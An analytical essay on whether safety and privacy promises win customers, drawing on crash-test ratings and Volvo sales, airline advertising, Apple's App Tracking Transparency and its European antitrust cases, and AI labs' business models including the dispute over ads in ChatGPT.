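A one-word grade also makes a car that barely reaches "good" look the same as one that far exceeds it. Most cars get four or five stars from the federal agency. Liu and colleagues combined crash-test measurements with records of fatal accidents to estimate each car's risk more exactly, then simulated what Americans would have bought in 2013–2017 if they had seen that number instead of a grade. They estimate 7.4% fewer deaths, or about 1,850 fewer a year. The simulation doesn't account for the many buyers who might ignore a more complicated number, so the true gain could well be smaller. But if the estimate is roughly right, buyers who care about safety still lack information that would change which car they choose.

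Liu and colleagues also point out that a carmaker earns more from a safer car only if the improvement wins over buyers who were hesitating between that car and a rival's. Loyal customers may care a lot about safety, but if they would have bought the car anyway, their concern gives the company no reason to spend money on it. Surveys that ask everybody how much they value safety don't separate these two groups. In a 2010 poll, 86% of American drivers called safety a very important consideration when buying a vehicle, but a manufacturer can learn almost nothing from that figure about how many extra cars a better frame would sell.

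### The Volvo dealers' good week

In August 2012, the Volvo S60 earned the top grade in the institute's harder frontal test, which let the institute look at sales directly. The story got an estimated 204 million views on American television. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) covers 206 of Volvo's 314 American dealers, interviewed by telephone two to three weeks later. About half (49%) reported more interest in the S60, and 55% said more customers were mentioning Volvo's safety. The 158 dealers who gave sales figures sold 376 S60s in the week after the announcement, up 41% from 267 the week before. Their sales of all Volvos rose 18%, from 809 to 956.

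Those numbers come from a weak study design. Dealers reported their own figures to the institute, which had an interest in good news because it wants its ratings to matter. The headline figure compares one week with another, and there was no control group, such as dealers of a similar brand that the institute hadn't just praised. Cicchino does warn that sales vary from week to week, and her report includes figures from 156 dealers for two further weeks, which make the problem easy to see.

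| Week in 2012 | All Volvos sold | S60s sold | S60 share of sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 29 – August 4 | 1,046 | 317 | 30% |
| August 5–11 | 798 | 261 | 33% |
| August 12–18 (results published on the 14th) | 822 | 329 | 40% |
| August 19–25 | 944 | 369 | 39% |

Volvo sales happened to be low in the week before the announcement. Dealers sold more Volvos two weeks before the announcement than in the week after it, perhaps because the earlier week included the end of July and dealers were trying to meet monthly targets. Compared with the average of the two weeks before the announcement, S60 sales in the week after it were up about 28%, but total Volvo sales were up only about 2%.

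The S60 result seems real, because the model's share of Volvo sales jumped when the test results came out and stayed up. The benefit to the rest of the range mostly disappears, so one good safety result may not lift a whole brand. Some of the extra S60 buyers had probably planned to buy a different Volvo.

The institute repeated the exercise in 2013 with 275 Subaru dealers and 275 Jeep dealers, as IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) describes. The Subaru Forester had done well, and its sales rose 14%. One Jeep model had been rated poor and another marginal, but Jeep dealers reported roughly flat sales, with the poorly rated Patriot down 2%. Jeep's sales are a rough guide to how other sport utility vehicles sold in the same weeks, but Jeep isn't a proper control group because the institute had just criticised it. That criticism seems to have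 had little effect on Jeep's sales. If that holds more generally, ratings help careful companies without hurting careless ones much. The results may show only that a good rating in the news raises sales of some cars for at least a couple of weeks, which is a narrower claim than the "Safety sells" of the institute's president, Adrian Lund.

### What an award is worth

*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Duong and Scott, gives a much better estimate. They used official records of new cars registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to estimate how much a Top Safety Pick award adds to a model's sales.

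The obvious approach is to compare sales of cars with and without the award. It fails because award-winning cars probably differ in other ways that buyers notice. They may be better built, or they may be duller to look at. Duong and Scott get around this with a quirk of the award, which is that the institute changes the requirements nearly every year. For 2017, one of its eight tests didn't count towards the award at all. For 2018, a car needed at least "acceptable" on that test. A car with a "marginal" result could therefore qualify one year and miss out the next without any change to the car. In simplified form, their equation is:

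log(sales) = β × award + test results + model + (city × make × year) + error

The test-results term controls for how the car did on each of the eight tests. The model term controls for whatever is constant about a model, such as the Honda Civic, and the bracketed term controls for anything that affected, for example, all Hondas in Houston in 2018. β is then mostly the difference the award makes when the safety results are the same.

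The estimated effect of the award is roughly 11% more sales (β ≈ 0.11), which would raise a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%.

This is stronger evidence than the dealer survey because it covers six years, uses sales from a state registry, and holds the car's safety results fixed in the comparison. As a check, Duong and Scott also scored each year's cars under the rules of other years. The current rules affected sales, while old rules no longer in use had no clear effect. The estimates in that check are imprecise, partly because the rules didn't change much in some years.

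Duong and Scott acknowledge that dealers and manufacturers advertise the awards they get, so the 11% includes the effect of advertising as well as buyers' desire for safety. They also assume that buyers respond to the award and not to the individual test results, though the institute publishes both. And because the award arrives after the manufacturer has set its list price, the study measures how many more people choose the car but gives little evidence of how much extra they would pay for it.

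The paper also contains a result that can't be right. To measure how much protection the award represents, Duong and Scott analysed two-car collisions in Texas and estimated that an award-winning car cuts the chance of a death by 0.18 percentage points. The average chance in their sample was only 0.11%, so they report a 160 percent reduction, which would leave fewer than zero deaths. Their method fits a straight line to a very rare event, and the line can go below zero. This error doesn't affect the sales estimate, which doesn't use the collision data. But the paper is a draft with at least one serious problem, and its 11% sales estimate should be treated as a good first estimate until somebody reproduces it in another state.

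More cautious evidence suggests that cars with higher ratings protect drivers better. Cicchino cites a 2005 study in which drivers of cars rated good in the older frontal test had 74% lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of cars rated poor. Even that figure may overstate the cars' effect, since Liu and colleagues found signs that careful drivers pick highly rated cars.

The car evidence supports the second premise, that buyers can tell which seller is safer, but only when they have outside help. The Texas buyers followed a badge rather than judging safety for themselves, and some of them switched cars when the rules for the badge changed but the cars didn't. Following a badge works well as long as the people awarding it are competent and hard to influence. The institute is well placed to meet those conditions because insurers pay for it, and insurers lose money when people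 get hurt.

The evidence for the first premise is more mixed. In 1956, about one Ford buyer in seven put safety first, and a safety award now seems to account for about a tenth of a model's sales. That is enough for a company to want the award, but most buyers still choose mainly for other reasons.

### Why airlines keep quiet

Unlike Volvo, airlines almost never mention safety in their advertisements, even though they spend heavily on it and their passengers care about it at least as much as car buyers do. Gioino uses this to argue that Anthropic is wrong to talk so much about the dangers of AI.

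Her account draws on Richard Popp, a historian of advertising. She reports that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because each might remind people of a crash. The rule against showing maintenance, which keeps planes in the air, is almost the reverse of Daniela Amodei's argument that customers trust a carmaker more when it publishes its crash tests.

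Popp's own article, *Commercial pacification*, covers American airline advertising from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to its abstract, advertisers treated fear of flying as a marketing problem and designed campaigns to reduce it. They saw the fear as feminine and as a sign of an immature mind. His university's summary, UWM's *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight*, adds that they sometimes went about reducing it "not so subtly". So airlines were not entirely silent about safety, but they addressed it by making flying look normal and nervous passengers look childish.

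Gioino's other example is Pan Am, which advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats in the 1980s. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, told her that this convinced the whole industry to drop the word "safe". But Pan Am's problem was that it very publicly failed to keep a promise. That is a good reason to be careful about promises, and it is a different problem from reminding people of danger.

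Staying silent about safety makes more sense for airlines than for carmakers, for at least two reasons. A nervous passenger can stay at home or drive, while most people who worry about car crashes still need a car. Regulators also hold airlines to similar standards, so few passengers believe that one big airline is much safer than another. An airline that raised the subject would frighten some customers away from flying and win very few from its rivals.

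GM had the same worry about Ford in 1956, and Ford's market share can't settle it, because market share doesn't measure whether the whole market shrank. Carmakers built about a million fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955. Seat belt advertisements are very unlikely to have caused the drop, since 1955 had been a record year, but the registration shares would look the same either way.

A safety campaign that frightens buyers can help a smaller company and still hurt a market leader that runs the same one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the campaign adds two points to the market share of the company that runs it and drives 5% of all buyers away. A company that starts with 28%, about Ford's share, would end up with 30% of the shrunken market, or 28.5% of the original, a slight gain. A company that starts with 51%, like GM, would end up with 53% of the shrunken market, or about 50.4% of the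 original, a slight loss. It would lose more if the smaller company ran the campaign. Market leaders therefore have good reason to hope that smaller rivals, who can gain from it, don't raise the subject of danger.

### Anthropic's hard questions

Anthropic is a challenger with the general public. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) described OpenAI as dominating the consumer market when Anthropic started advertising there in September 2025. That multimillion-dollar campaign used the slogan "Keep thinking". A campaign in summer 2026 dealt much more with danger. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), published on July 9, listed questions that worry people, including whether AI makes the world more dangerous, and said that "it's our job to address them."

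The television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" opens with a burning house. It then shows facial-recognition surveillance, a person sleeping on the street and rows of gravestones, while voices ask whether AI can be trusted and who would stop it if necessary. The tone becomes hopeful only later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had thought the advertisement was satire, according to NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire*. Many other people on X found it creepy or bleak, and several marketing professionals said viewers would remember the graves and forget the call for accountability. Some defended it as honest, and one called it beautiful.

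This is poor evidence about whether the advertisement worked. People who post about advertisements aren't a sample of the people who might buy the product, and Altman runs the main competitor. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* counted 3.3 million views on X, but views don't show what people thought of it. The article also mentions a more favourable theory, that companies in distrusted industries can gain credibility by admitting harm first, as some banks tried to do after the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether Claude gained or lost customers.

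Gioino supports her argument with opinion polls. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from a year earlier. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Dario Amodei doesn't think warnings are the main cause. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades. He also thought a cheerful advertising campaign would fail, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the polls show only that distrust rose, so they can't help us choose between his explanation and Gioino's.

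Quinnipiac's poll also weakens the airline comparison, because use of AI kept climbing while people said they distrusted it. Somebody who is afraid of flying can avoid planes, but people seem to use AI despite disliking it, perhaps because their employer expects it or because it is free and useful. If so, a lab that stresses danger isn't shrinking the market much so far. It could still make people more willing to vote for strict rules, which would affect every lab, including the one that ran the advertisement.

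Anthropic's advertisement has a more basic weakness that Ford's campaign didn't have. Ford raised a frightening subject and then offered the customer a belt and a padded dashboard. Anthropic's film raises fears about surveillance, war graves and losing control of AI, but subscribing to Claude doesn't protect anybody from them. The company can instead offer a reason to believe that it will behave better than its rivals, but its audience is sceptical. In Anthropic's own survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions about how AI is developed and used. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% picked putting safety ahead of growth, and 47% picked making the companies legally liable for harm.

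## How Apple set privacy against advertising-funded rivals

Apple's privacy promise is harder for rivals to copy than Ford's seat belts were. Chevrolet could have matched the belts for about $25 a car, judging by Ford's own estimate, but Apple's advertising-funded rivals could match its promise only by giving up part of their income.

Apple earns most of its money by selling iPhones and other devices. Much of the rest comes from services, including the commission it takes on App Store purchases and what Google pays to be the iPhone's default search engine. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy. If all three companies stopped tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, Apple would lose very little revenue and Meta would lose a lot.

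### From an open letter to a billboard

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, wrote in an open letter on Apple's website in September 2014 that people had begun to realise that when an online service is free, "you're not the customer. You're the product." He added that Apple sold products and didn't need to build profiles of its customers for advertisers. The timing was probably deliberate, since thieves had broken into celebrities' iCloud accounts and published their private photographs a few weeks earlier.

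Apple's argument about its business model was cleverer than a promise to be careful. Privacy is close to a credence quality, because the owner of a phone can't see what a company does with her data on its own servers. But she can see that Apple charges a lot for a phone, and can infer that it has less reason than Facebook to sell access to her. This partly made up for the lack of anything like a crash test, though it was weaker evidence because it was evidence only of Apple's motives. The theft of the photographs had nothing to do with advertising. Motives can also change. Cook admitted in the letter that Apple ran one small advertising network. Apple closed it in 2016, but in October of that year it started selling advertisements in the App Store's search results.

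Cook wrote another well-known letter in February 2016, when he refused to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. In January 2019 Apple advertised its privacy on the side of a Las Vegas hotel during the city's annual electronics show, with the slogan "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone" on an enormous sign. That wasn't true of most iPhones at the time, because any app could read a number that identified the phone to advertisers unless the owner had found the setting that turned this off.

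A 2021 television advertisement was easier to defend because it showed a button that any viewer with an up-to-date iPhone could press. In it, a man buys a coffee and takes a taxi, and the people he deals with follow him around and tell strangers about him. At home, he taps the button on his iPhone and they disappear.

### How App Tracking Transparency works

The button was part of App Tracking Transparency (ATT), Apple's rule that an iPhone app must ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and sites. *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025), a ruling against ATT by France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes in great detail how the rule works.

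Since 2012, Apple has given each iPhone a random advertising number, the Identifier for Advertisers, which is the same in every app. Suppose somebody looks at running shoes in a shop's app. The app sends her phone's number and a record of the shoes to an advertising network. When she later opens a newspaper's app, it sends the network the same number and asks for an advertisement, and the network sends back one for the shoes. If she buys them, the shop's app reports the number again, and the shop learns that the advertisement worked. Without a shared number, the network could not connect these three records to the same person.

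Apple announced ATT in June 2020 and planned to introduce it that September, but delayed it until 26 April 2021 because app developers and advertising companies objected strongly. In the meantime, Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements in which it claimed to be standing up for small businesses.

Since then, to get the number, an app has had to show a pop-up window that Apple designed. The main text, which the publisher can't change, is a request to let the app "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". The publisher can add about a sentence underneath to make its case, and the user chooses between two buttons. The window generally appears only once, so a user who changes her mind has to go into the phone's settings. Apple also forbids publishers to withhold features from users who refuse.

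If a user refuses, the iPhone's operating system stops the app from reading the number. Apple's rules also forbid the app to recognise her by other means, such as matching scrambled versions of her email address or fingerprinting, which means identifying a phone by a combination of details such as its language, time zone and software version. Apple reviews apps and can remove them from the store for breaking these rules, but it can't see what a company does with data on the company's own servers. The refusal is therefore partly a request, as the button's label, "Ask App Not to Track", suggests.

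After a user refuses tracking, publishers can still use the data they collect themselves, because Apple counts only the linking of one company's data with another's as tracking. Facebook, for example, can combine what somebody does on Facebook and on Instagram. Apple also gives each publisher a second identifier, which is the same across all of that publisher's apps but different from other publishers', and which remains available even after a refusal. Voodoo, a French games company, told people who had refused tracking that they would see only non-personalised advertisements, but kept reading this identifier for advertising. Apple's rules allowed that, but French privacy law didn't, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Voodoo in December 2022. Advertisers can also use a free Apple tool that reports, after a delay, how many installations a campaign produced, without identifying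 users.

### What Apple kept for itself

Apple chooses which App Store advertisements to show customers using their age, gender and location, the content they have downloaded from Apple and, in some countries, the news they read. It protects their privacy by letting advertisers target only groups of at least 5,000 people and by replacing each customer's account identifier with random ones before its advertising servers receive a request.

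Apple also says that it doesn't track anybody. That is true by its own definition, since it doesn't combine its data with other companies' data. But until European law began to force a change, the App Store was the only place to get iPhone apps, so Apple's "own" data includes records of what people download and buy from a huge number of other companies. The French regulator noticed that Apple is inconsistent, since it requires developers to tell customers that Apple is a third party to their contract, yet treats data from those same sales as its own. In 2020, Britain's competition regulator had used a wider definition of tracking, which includes following somebody across several apps of a single company and would seem to cover Apple.

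For nearly five months after the rule took effect, Apple personalised its advertisements by default without asking its own users for permission. The switch to turn this off was at the bottom of the phone's privacy menu, while the controls for other companies' tracking were near the top. In September 2021 Apple introduced a permission window headed "Personalized Ads", which began with an explanation of how such advertisements help people discover apps. MediaLaws' *Privacy Protection or Abuse of a Dominant Position* points out that the window doesn't use the word "tracking" to describe what Apple is asking for. The CNIL fined Apple €8 million over the earlier period but accepted the new window as a valid way of getting consent.

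### What the rule cost Meta and Apple

Meta's chief financial officer, David Wehner, estimated in February 2022 that Apple's change would cost the company about $10 billion that year. *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (Dachwitz, 2026) still cites the estimate in covering the German competition case. The expected loss was roughly 8.5% of Meta's 2021 revenue of about $118 billion.

The $10 billion figure was Meta's own, and Meta had a reason to blame somebody else for a bad year. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022, to about $117 billion. Even with the whole $10 billion added back, revenue would have grown only about 7%, compared with 37% the year before, so Apple can't have caused most of the slowdown. Still, a loss of even a few billion dollars from one pop-up window would be serious.

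Apple doesn't publish its advertising revenue, so nobody outside the company can properly compare the years before and after the rule. Bloomberg reported in August 2022 that it was about $4 billion a year, or 1% of Apple's total revenue of $394 billion. If Apple had put its own advertising under a rule that cut this revenue by the same 8.5%, it would have lost about $340 million, less than 0.1% of its total revenue. As a share of total revenue, Meta's loss would be about a hundred times larger. There was never a gap like that between Volvo and other carmakers, because they could fit a three-point belt without changing how they made money.

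ATT also affects advertising companies unequally, hurting them more the more they rely on other companies' data. Google, one of the biggest advertising companies in the world, was among the better protected. It told the French investigators that it had stopped using the advertising number in its own iPhone apps and had redesigned them so that it wouldn't have to show the pop-up, though YouTube, one of those apps, reversed course in 2024. Google could do this because it learns so much from its own services. Meta called the number essential. Small publishers are in the worst position, since they know little about their readers and depend on data that other companies collected.

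The evidence that Apple's own advertising gained from the rule is suggestive but imprecise. The *Executive Summary* of the case against Apple by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, concludes that the company's advertising division increased its revenue and handled more advertisements, but gives no figures. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's share of the app downloads that came from clicks on advertisements had risen from 17% to 58% in a year, according to Branch, a company that measures mobile marketing. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because ATT made it harder to tell which downloads came from Meta's advertisements, and some of those downloads may be missing from the data.

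Apple could also gain when apps switch from advertising to charging users. It takes a commission when customers pay for an app or a subscription, but it generally gets nothing from advertisements that other companies show in their apps. If a publisher replaces advertising that earns $10 a year per user with a $10 annual subscription, Apple gets $3 at its standard 30% rate, or $1.50 at the reduced 15% rate. The AGCM found that Apple's commissions rose, although App Store sales could have grown for many other reasons.

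### What happened to tracking

The French investigators collected consent rates for several kinds of request.

| Who asked for consent | Share of people who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Publishers, in their own consent windows | 65–83% |
| French websites, in cookie banners | 59% |
| Publishers, in Apple's ATT window (2022) | 35–47% |
| Apple, in its "Personalized Ads" window | about 20% |

The first and third figures came from the publishers, the last from Apple, and the one for websites from the CNIL. All of them had a stake in the argument, but the publishers' numbers are similar to those in the trade press, and outside estimates of the share of users who agree to tracking in the ATT window are also below half.

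In Apple's window, 35–47% of people agreed to tracking, and up to twice as many agreed when publishers wrote the question. Neither number reliably measures what people want, because Apple wrote its question to make people think twice and publishers design their windows to get a yes. In a British survey that Apple submitted, 70% of respondents said they didn't consent to online tracking for advertising, which is closer to the result in Apple's window. Invisibly, which has its own interest in selling consent-based data, ran the survey.

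Publishers quickly lost access to the advertising number. At the Daily Mail, the share of advertising requests that included it fell from 68% to 33% in May and June 2021, and by October 2022 it averaged 27%. In Europe, a publisher needs consent in both its own window and Apple's. At the midpoints of the two ranges of consent rates, 74% and 41%, about 30% of people would agree to both if the two answers were independent.

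*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) used experiments with tens of thousands of advertisers to estimate that the typical cost of winning one extra customer would rise from about $44 to about $60 if Meta couldn't use data from outside its own apps. Meta supplied the data and employed two of the four researchers. ATT's real effect on the average advertiser should be smaller, because the estimate assumes a total loss of outside data, whereas many iPhone owners agree to tracking and Android owners never see Apple's question.

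Aridor and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* that online shops that relied most on Meta's advertising lost revenue compared with those that relied on it less. Small shops did worst. So Facebook had a point when its newspaper campaign warned of harm to small businesses, though it was presumably most worried about its own business.

Users got less protection than Apple's television advertisement suggested. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba, Van Kleek and colleagues, mostly computer scientists at Oxford, compared versions of 1,759 British App Store apps from before and after the new rules. The rules made it harder for apps to get the advertising number, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code that sends data to advertising and analytics companies) as before. The researchers also found a few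 apps using fingerprinting to create a shared identifier on a company's servers, which Apple forbids. The rules seem to have worked well where the operating system enforces them and much less well where Apple depends on publishers to obey.

### The competition cases

French advertising associations complained about ATT in October 2020, before it took effect. The Autorité de la concurrence refused to suspend the rule in 2021 but kept investigating, and in March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position. The Autorité accepted the rule's aim but condemned the way Apple had carried it out, according to its case summary, *Targeted advertising*.

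Its main objection is that users have to accept tracking in two windows but can refuse it in one. European privacy law requires publishers to get informed consent for using people's data in advertising, and Apple's window doesn't contain enough information to count, so publishers have to ask again in their own window. Apple asks only once about its own advertisements. The CNIL advised in 2022 that a small change, such as adding a clickable link, could make Apple's window legally sufficient while keeping the protection for users. Apple knew about the advice but didn't change the window.

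This objection is legally strong, but the double request probably explains the smaller part of what publishers lost. In the rough calculation above, removing the second request would raise the share of people who agree from 30% to 41%, still far below the 74% that publishers get in windows they design themselves. The gain would be even smaller if people who accept one window also tend to accept the other.

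The investigation was also biased, as Apple argued. Two-thirds of the companies that answered the investigators' questions belonged to the associations behind the complaint, and the investigators didn't question any consumer groups. The Autorité replied that these associations represent much of the industry and that the CNIL had given its view on privacy. The second answer is much stronger, because the CNIL's job is to protect users and it still found Apple's design needlessly complicated.

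Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, reached almost the same conclusion. Its *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro for abuse* (2025) announced the penalty that December and gave the double request as the reason. The Italian data protection authority had told the AGCM that Apple could protect users equally well with less burden on developers. The AGCM described the abuse as ongoing, and JURIST's *Italy fines Apple $116 million for breach of competition law* (2025) reports that the regulator ordered Apple to stop and to report back within 90 days.

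Apple said it would appeal in Italy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature*. Its French appeal is still undecided. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the advertising associations from the case, according to an unofficial record, *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. The two fines total about six hours of Apple's revenue, so any changes to the rule matter much more to the company than the money.

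Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, got Apple to change its rules without fining it. It sent Apple its objections in February 2025, consulted the industry on Apple's proposed remedies that December, and made them binding in August 2026. The law it used bars very large digital companies from favoring their own services over competitors' services. In its announcement, *Apple ändert Regeln für personalisierte Werbung in Apps*, the authority explains that the wording, design and choices in Apple's own consent window made users more likely to agree, while Apple made agreement harder in other companies' apps.

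According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple has to remove a hand-shaped warning symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt. Publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want personalised advertising, and three ways to avoid asking the same person twice. Apple has four months from formal delivery of the decision, so the deadline is mid-December 2026 at the earliest. An independent trustee will monitor the commitments for seven years. Apple will make the same changes in almost all other EU countries, according to Digitec's *German Cartel Office forces Apple to adjust tracking protection*.

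ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026), a statement by the German advertising industry's association, one of the complainants, overstates this result. It claims that the authority found a breach of German and European law. The authority's own announcement describes a preliminary assessment, followed by commitments that closed the case, and Apple never admitted a breach.

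Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, attacks the decision from the other side. He thinks users had a short, clear warning and will now have to get through manipulative clutter to avoid tracking. He has a point about the 4,000 characters, which are more than many newspaper articles contain. Most people won't read them, and a publisher can use the space to make refusal sound irresponsible. Dachwitz adds that Meta belongs to one of the associations that joined the complaint, so the small publishers most visible in the case had a very large ally.

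### Apple's reply

Apple's basic defence is that people didn't know how much companies tracked them and that privacy law didn't give them enough control. In France, it argued that the rule applies to every publisher on the same terms and that one standard window is easier to understand than whatever each publisher would write. It also claimed to be stricter with itself than it had to be, because it has asked users for permission since 2021, while many companies that use only their own data for advertising never let people refuse.

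The best evidence for Apple is the last row of the table. Only about 20% of people agree when they see Apple's own window, which suggests that its wording wasn't very manipulative. The Autorité used the same figure to argue that people dislike advertising based on a company's own data at least as much as they dislike tracking between companies. Both readings can be right, and the low rate also undermines Apple's reason for treating its own data as a separate and milder case. It doesn't excuse the months in 2021 when Apple didn't ask.

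In Germany, Apple argued that the rule also lets it compete by offering an especially high level of data protection. Apple could openly say that privacy was part of its competitive strategy, since winning customers with a better product is legal. After the decision, Apple said it still considered the existing window clear and effective, and claimed that German data protection authorities agreed. It had accepted the changes so that it could keep offering the feature in Europe, according to the statement translated in appgefahren's *Apple lenkt bei App Tracking Transparency in Deutschland ein*.

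### Protection and advantage at once

A privacy measure can both protect users and favour the company that introduced it. iPhone owners can refuse tracking with one tap, and more than half of them do. Apple gave up almost nothing, while Meta expected to lose billions and small publishers lost income that many of them needed. All three competition authorities accepted that Apple is free to protect its users more than the law requires. iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026) quotes the Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, saying so.

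Harm to rivals isn't a good test of whether a safety or privacy measure is sincere, because almost any useful measure will hurt the companies that were doing the harmful thing. A better test is whether a fairer version would protect people equally well. The CNIL thought one would, with just an added link. Apple could also have shown its own users an equally blunt warning from the start. That would have cost it very little, since advertising was only about 1% of its revenue. I suspect Apple was sincere about privacy and careless about fairness, perhaps because it was convenient to define tracking as something only other companies do, and nobody inside had much reason to object. But a deliberate plan to help its advertising business would look much the same from outside, and Apple gave the French investigators no internal documents on why it put its own advertising switch at the bottom of the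 menu.

The new windows may help show how much Apple's design mattered. If agreement stays around 40% after the warning hand and the word "tracking" are gone, most people who refused probably meant it. If it rises sharply, the result will be harder to interpret, because Apple will have stopped discouraging people just as publishers got 4,000 characters to persuade them.

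## What AI labs' safety positioning sells, and to whom

Apple could promise privacy cheaply because it earned its money from phones, while the same promise would have cost Meta billions. A safety promise protects a lab from imitators in this way only if its rivals earn money from something the promise rules out. The protection therefore depends on how each lab earns its money. It also depends on exactly what the lab promises, because "safety" covers several goods with very different costs.

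### How the labs earn their money

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay by the amount of text its models process. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes roughly 80% of the company's revenue to them, and most of the rest presumably comes from paid Claude subscriptions. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that payment by use would remain the "substantial majority" of revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and thezvi cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue, or roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

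*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists OpenAI's sources of income as consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage fees from developers, and advertising. Advertising, the newest and probably the smallest, was earning $1 billion a year on an annualized basis by the end of August 2026. OpenAI is private, and press reports of its total annualized revenue ranged from just over $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion in late September. The higher figure came from unnamed sources. By those figures, advertising supplied between 1.4% and 2.5% of the total.

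Advertising supplied roughly three-quarters of the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about 98% of Meta's. Google sells ads around the AI answers in its search engine. Since December 2025, in most countries outside Europe, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the ads they see. Google also sells access to its Gemini models through its cloud business, where it competes directly with Anthropic.

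xAI, Elon Musk's lab and the maker of the chatbot Grok, belongs to SpaceX. It sells subscriptions and access to its models, and it is part of the same company as the social network X, which sells advertising. Its owner also rents out computing power, and Anthropic is an enormous tenant. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic has also committed about $114.5 billion to Google for cloud computing, and Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Two of Anthropic's competitors therefore make money when Claude sells well, and they don't have to copy any of its safety practices to do so.

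### Advertisements in ChatGPT

The closest parallel to Apple's quarrel with Facebook is the dispute over advertising in chatbots. OpenAI set out its plan on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February, for adults who use the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription. Business accounts and the more expensive subscriptions don't carry advertisements.

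Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how ChatGPT picks an advertisement. An AI model reads the conversation, infers what the user might want to buy, and writes a search query. If somebody asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new range, the model may search for hiking shoes, although the user never connected the two questions. The system then retrieves matching advertisements, filters and scores them, and runs an auction among the best ones. Sometimes it shows no advertisement. If the user has left personalisation on, the model also considers non-sensitive information from past chats. Advertisers see totals, such as clicks and purchases, but not the conversations.

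OpenAI matches advertisements using data from its own product and reports totals to advertisers, which is roughly what Apple does in the App Store. This mostly wouldn't count as tracking under Apple's definition.

OpenAI also published principles for its advertising business, promising that advertisements would never influence ChatGPT's answers, that it wouldn't sell conversations to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would always offer a way to avoid advertising. During the test, it kept advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

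Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, which promises that Claude "will remain ad-free". Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. Anthropic argues that an assistant with no advertisers would look for the cause, while one funded by advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. It also argues that even ads shown outside the answer would encourage the company to maximise how long and how often people use the product, though the most useful conversation might be a short one.

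OpenAI's rules already exclude health, so a question about mortgages is a better example to use against it than the one about sleep. Financial services companies accounted for 2% of US ad spending on ChatGPT in April 2026 and 13% in September, according to Sensor Tower data in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. Somebody comparing loans can't easily tell whether an assistant gave a slightly worse answer because lenders pay its owner. OpenAI says this doesn't happen, but an outsider would find that hard to check.

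Anthropic turned the argument into a Super Bowl campaign the day before OpenAI's test began. In one commercial, a man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly, and the trainer starts selling him insoles that make him taller. In another, a therapist interrupts advice about a patient's mother to promote a dating site. Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's efforts to make money from ChatGPT, conceded that the commercials were funny. But he objected that OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*.

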